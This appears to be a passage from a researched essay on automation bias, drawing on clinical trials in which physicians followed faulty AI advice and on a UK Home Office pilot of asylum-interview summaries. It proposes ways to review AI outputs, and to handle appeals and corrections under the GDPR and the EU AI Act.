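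Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from summer 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group's recommendations were error-free, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

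The group with the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the difference on the three cases with faulty recommendations was about 28 points.

All of these physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial shows that physicians who have been taught about these errors can still be misled by them, which is a problem for a law that relies on overseers' awareness. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

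Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin diseases, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong, and the physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of them.

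### Evidence against a strong effect

Some trials have found very little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. Of 5,264 readings, only 12 became wrong because a pathologist adopted a wrong AI prediction.

That is 0.2% of the readings. The AI was wrong in only 120 of them, though, so pathologists followed it into an error in 10% of the cases where they could have. The total is low mainly because the AI was accurate. If it had been wrong ten times as often and the pathologists had been no more careful, about 120 readings would have become wrong. Still, 10% is much lower than one would expect from the mammogram experiment.

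Rosbach and colleagues also concluded that their experts were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own assessments. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) note the same disagreement across their field, where some studies found that people trusted AI over their own judgement and others found little or no sign of it. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many of the contradictions arise because studies use different tasks and kinds of users.

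### Why the results differ

Expertise usually helps. The very experienced radiologists resisted more of the wrong suggestions, and in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the experts with more years of practice moved less towards the AI's estimate. But Roy and colleagues cite an older study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which computer prompts raised cancer detection by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six strongest. Skilled readers make more correct judgements that a prompt can overturn. An office that assigns its best people to review a model's output should therefore test whether they do better without it.

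Time pressure makes people rely more on AI. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts ten seconds for half of the images. The AI's advice turned 19 right assessments into wrong ones with the countdown and another 19 without it. But the errors were larger under time pressure, with estimates off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. In practice, reviewers feel pressure because files pile up, which a countdown may not reproduce.

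People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A pathologist can compare a prediction with the image in a few seconds. Checking a summary against the transcript of a three-hour interview takes much longer, so reviewers will probably do it less often.

Explanations from an AI do not necessarily help reviewers catch its errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that highlighted parts of the image did not significantly reduce this loss. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, in which generated explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

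It also matters whether people make their own judgment before they see AI advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. One group judged a classroom situation, saw AI advice and then gave a final answer. The second saw the advice before making any judgment, and the third got no advice. An answer counted as correct only if the participant chose both the best teaching plan and the best reason for it.

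| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Those who judged first did about as well after misleading advice as the group without AI, and they lost little or nothing when the advice was good. The experiment doesn't show why. They may have looked harder at the evidence when they had to answer alone, or they may not have wanted to change an answer they had written down. That reluctance would also protect them from bad advice, but it should have made them do worse with good advice, and Yan found no significant sign of this.

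Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's does not always protect a correct answer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still abandoned 17 correct answers. It may not always be necessary either. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. That trial measured AI's overall benefit, whereas Yan deliberately included misleading advice, so both results can be true.

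In several of these experiments, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong, a much higher error rate than a usable system would have. Frequent errors may put reviewers on their guard. If only one output in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer may go a whole day without finding an error and stop looking. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare.

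### Summaries of asylum interviews

In 2025 the UK Home Office published an evaluation of a language model that summarises asylum interviews. A caseworker normally reads the whole transcript before deciding whether to grant protection. The summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the pilot.

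For every 1,000 cases, that would mean about 380 hours saved and 90 faulty summaries. The 9% combines two kinds of fault and covers only the summaries that the Home Office removed. It doesn't show how many errors remained in the others or how many of those the caseworkers noticed. The time saved doesn't show whether caseworkers made the right decisions.

An invented example shows why an error can be hard to notice. An applicant says in the interview, "They arrested my brother in 2019. They came for me in 2021." The summary reads, "Arrested in 2019." The applicant gave the year as 2021 at an earlier interview, so the caseworker sees a contradiction, doubts the whole account and refuses the claim.

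The caseworker needs to see the two original sentences beside the summary, because 2019 is a plausible year and rereading the summary alone would not reveal the mistake. A link to the right passage would let her find the mistake in seconds. Otherwise she would have to search the transcript, and if checking the summary took 23 minutes, the tool would save no time. The missing references are therefore a serious fault even in an accurate summary.

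Links don't help with omissions, such as a remark about torture that the summary leaves out. The software could instead show the full transcript with the passages used in the summary shaded, so that she could at least skim the rest. She could also ask the applicant about the apparent contradiction before relying on it. He would probably explain at once that it was his brother who was arrested in 2019.

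An asylum decision may not legally count as automated if a caseworker makes it using an AI summary of the evidence. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is automated only if it has no meaningful human involvement, and here the caseworker decides. But if she reads only the summary, she is judging a version of the evidence that the model selected. In the EU, the AI Act lists systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, but it exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, and a supplier might argue that a summary tool is one of them.

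### Comparing ways to review

Organisations can change how people review outputs as well as who reviews them. The options below deal with different problems, so an organisation will usually need more than one.

| Design | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides before seeing the output | Protects a correct first judgement | Saves little time |
| Each claim links to its evidence | Exposes invented or misreported facts | Doesn't reveal omissions |
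| Office plants test errors | Measures how many errors reviewers miss | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Somebody re-examines a random sample | Estimates how many errors get through | Leaves most individual errors in place |
| Reviewer can refuse the output | Lets a reviewer act on a doubt | Doesn't help with errors nobody notices |

Having caseworkers decide before they see the AI output works well when the output is a recommendation, such as "refuse", but badly when it is a summary, because a caseworker who has read the whole transcript no longer needs one. An office could instead ask caseworkers to read the transcript first in a random tenth of cases and then compare their notes with the summary. If this took an extra 23 minutes each time, it would add an average of 2.3 minutes per case across all cases, and the office would learn what the summaries leave out.

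The AI Act's strictest requirement for independent judgement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The Act exempts the police, border control and asylum authorities where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

Links to evidence need care because a source can persuade people without proving the point. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each cited source supported the assistant's answer. When the assistant was wrong, the physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. Some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because they already found the answer convincing.

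The citations still did more good than harm. When the assistant was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they saw support for it and 34% if they didn't. An office should therefore keep the links but ask reviewers a precise question about them, such as "Does this passage give the applicant's own date of arrest?", which is harder to answer carelessly than "Is this source supportive?"

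Warnings can also direct reviewers' attention to likely errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on medical tests, plus a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings were an average from three other language models, so a false recommendation that all three rated as accurate would get a green light. That could make reviewers less careful about errors that only a person might catch.

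An office can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers miss. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. A benefits office could change the working hours in 50 summaries and see how many its caseworkers correct. If they miss ten, the measured miss rate is 20%, though with 50 tests the true rate could be from about 10% to 34%. The planted errors should resemble those the model makes, and before a decision goes out, the software must remove any that the caseworkers missed. Regular tests may also keep reviewers alert, because they can expect to find errors.

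Random sampling estimates the error rate of the whole process. A second official decides a random sample of finished cases again from the original documents, without seeing the first decision. If 300 random cases contain no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the model, because checking only disagreements would miss the model's errors that reviewers accepted.

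Human review helps only if reviewers can act on what they find. In the NEH case, the agency's acting head recognised bad labels but could not save the grants. Rejecting an output also has to be practical. If a caseworker can accept an output with one click but must write a page to reject it, and her manager counts the cases she closes, she will probably accept most outputs. An office could instead require one sentence of reasons for either choice and leave rejected outputs out of her daily target.

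*From model failure to system harm* cites some recent research on oversight that similarly argues that a clinician's presence is not enough without sufficient knowledge, room to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. Ontario's doctors had the authority to correct their AI-written notes, but the province did not require the software to prompt them to confirm that they had read the notes.

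### Explanation, appeal and reversal

Some errors will get past any reviewer, and the person affected is often best placed to find them. In the benefits case, the office told the woman only that her hours exceeded the limit, so she might have assumed she had misunderstood the rule. If it had written, "We refused your claim because we recorded that you will work 24 hours a week from the summer," she would have seen the mistake at once. A useful explanation includes the facts the office relied on and where it got them.

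A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

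Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, but the rules for those uses don't apply until December 2027, so it will probably have little effect before then.

The official who hears an appeal should start from the original evidence, such as the employer's letter or the interview transcript, and not rely only on the summary and score. She should form her own view before she sees the first decision, and she shouldn't be the person who approved it. If a wrong decision could leave someone homeless or unsafe, the office should keep paying an existing benefit, or delay a removal from the country, until the appeal is over.

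Deadlines for appeals also matter. If an office automates its first decisions so that it can refuse a claim in minutes, but takes six months to hear an appeal, it has sped up only the step that can do harm. It should use some of the time it saves on first decisions to hear appeals faster.

After a successful appeal, the office should correct its records as well as the decision. If the false figure of 24 hours remains in the woman's file, the same model may use it again next year. The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and the organisation must normally pass the correction on to anyone who received the data. The office would therefore have to correct the summary and tell any other agency that had received the false figure. It should also recalculate the score.

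The office should then look for other people with the same problem. Many of them won't appeal, because they trust the letter, don't understand it or have no one to help them. Software can search every refused claim for a number in the summary that doesn't appear in the applicant's documents. That search would have found the 24. It will also flag some correct figures, such as a weekly total that the model calculated from daily hours. An official should therefore check each flagged claim against the original documents and reopen those that the office refused in error.
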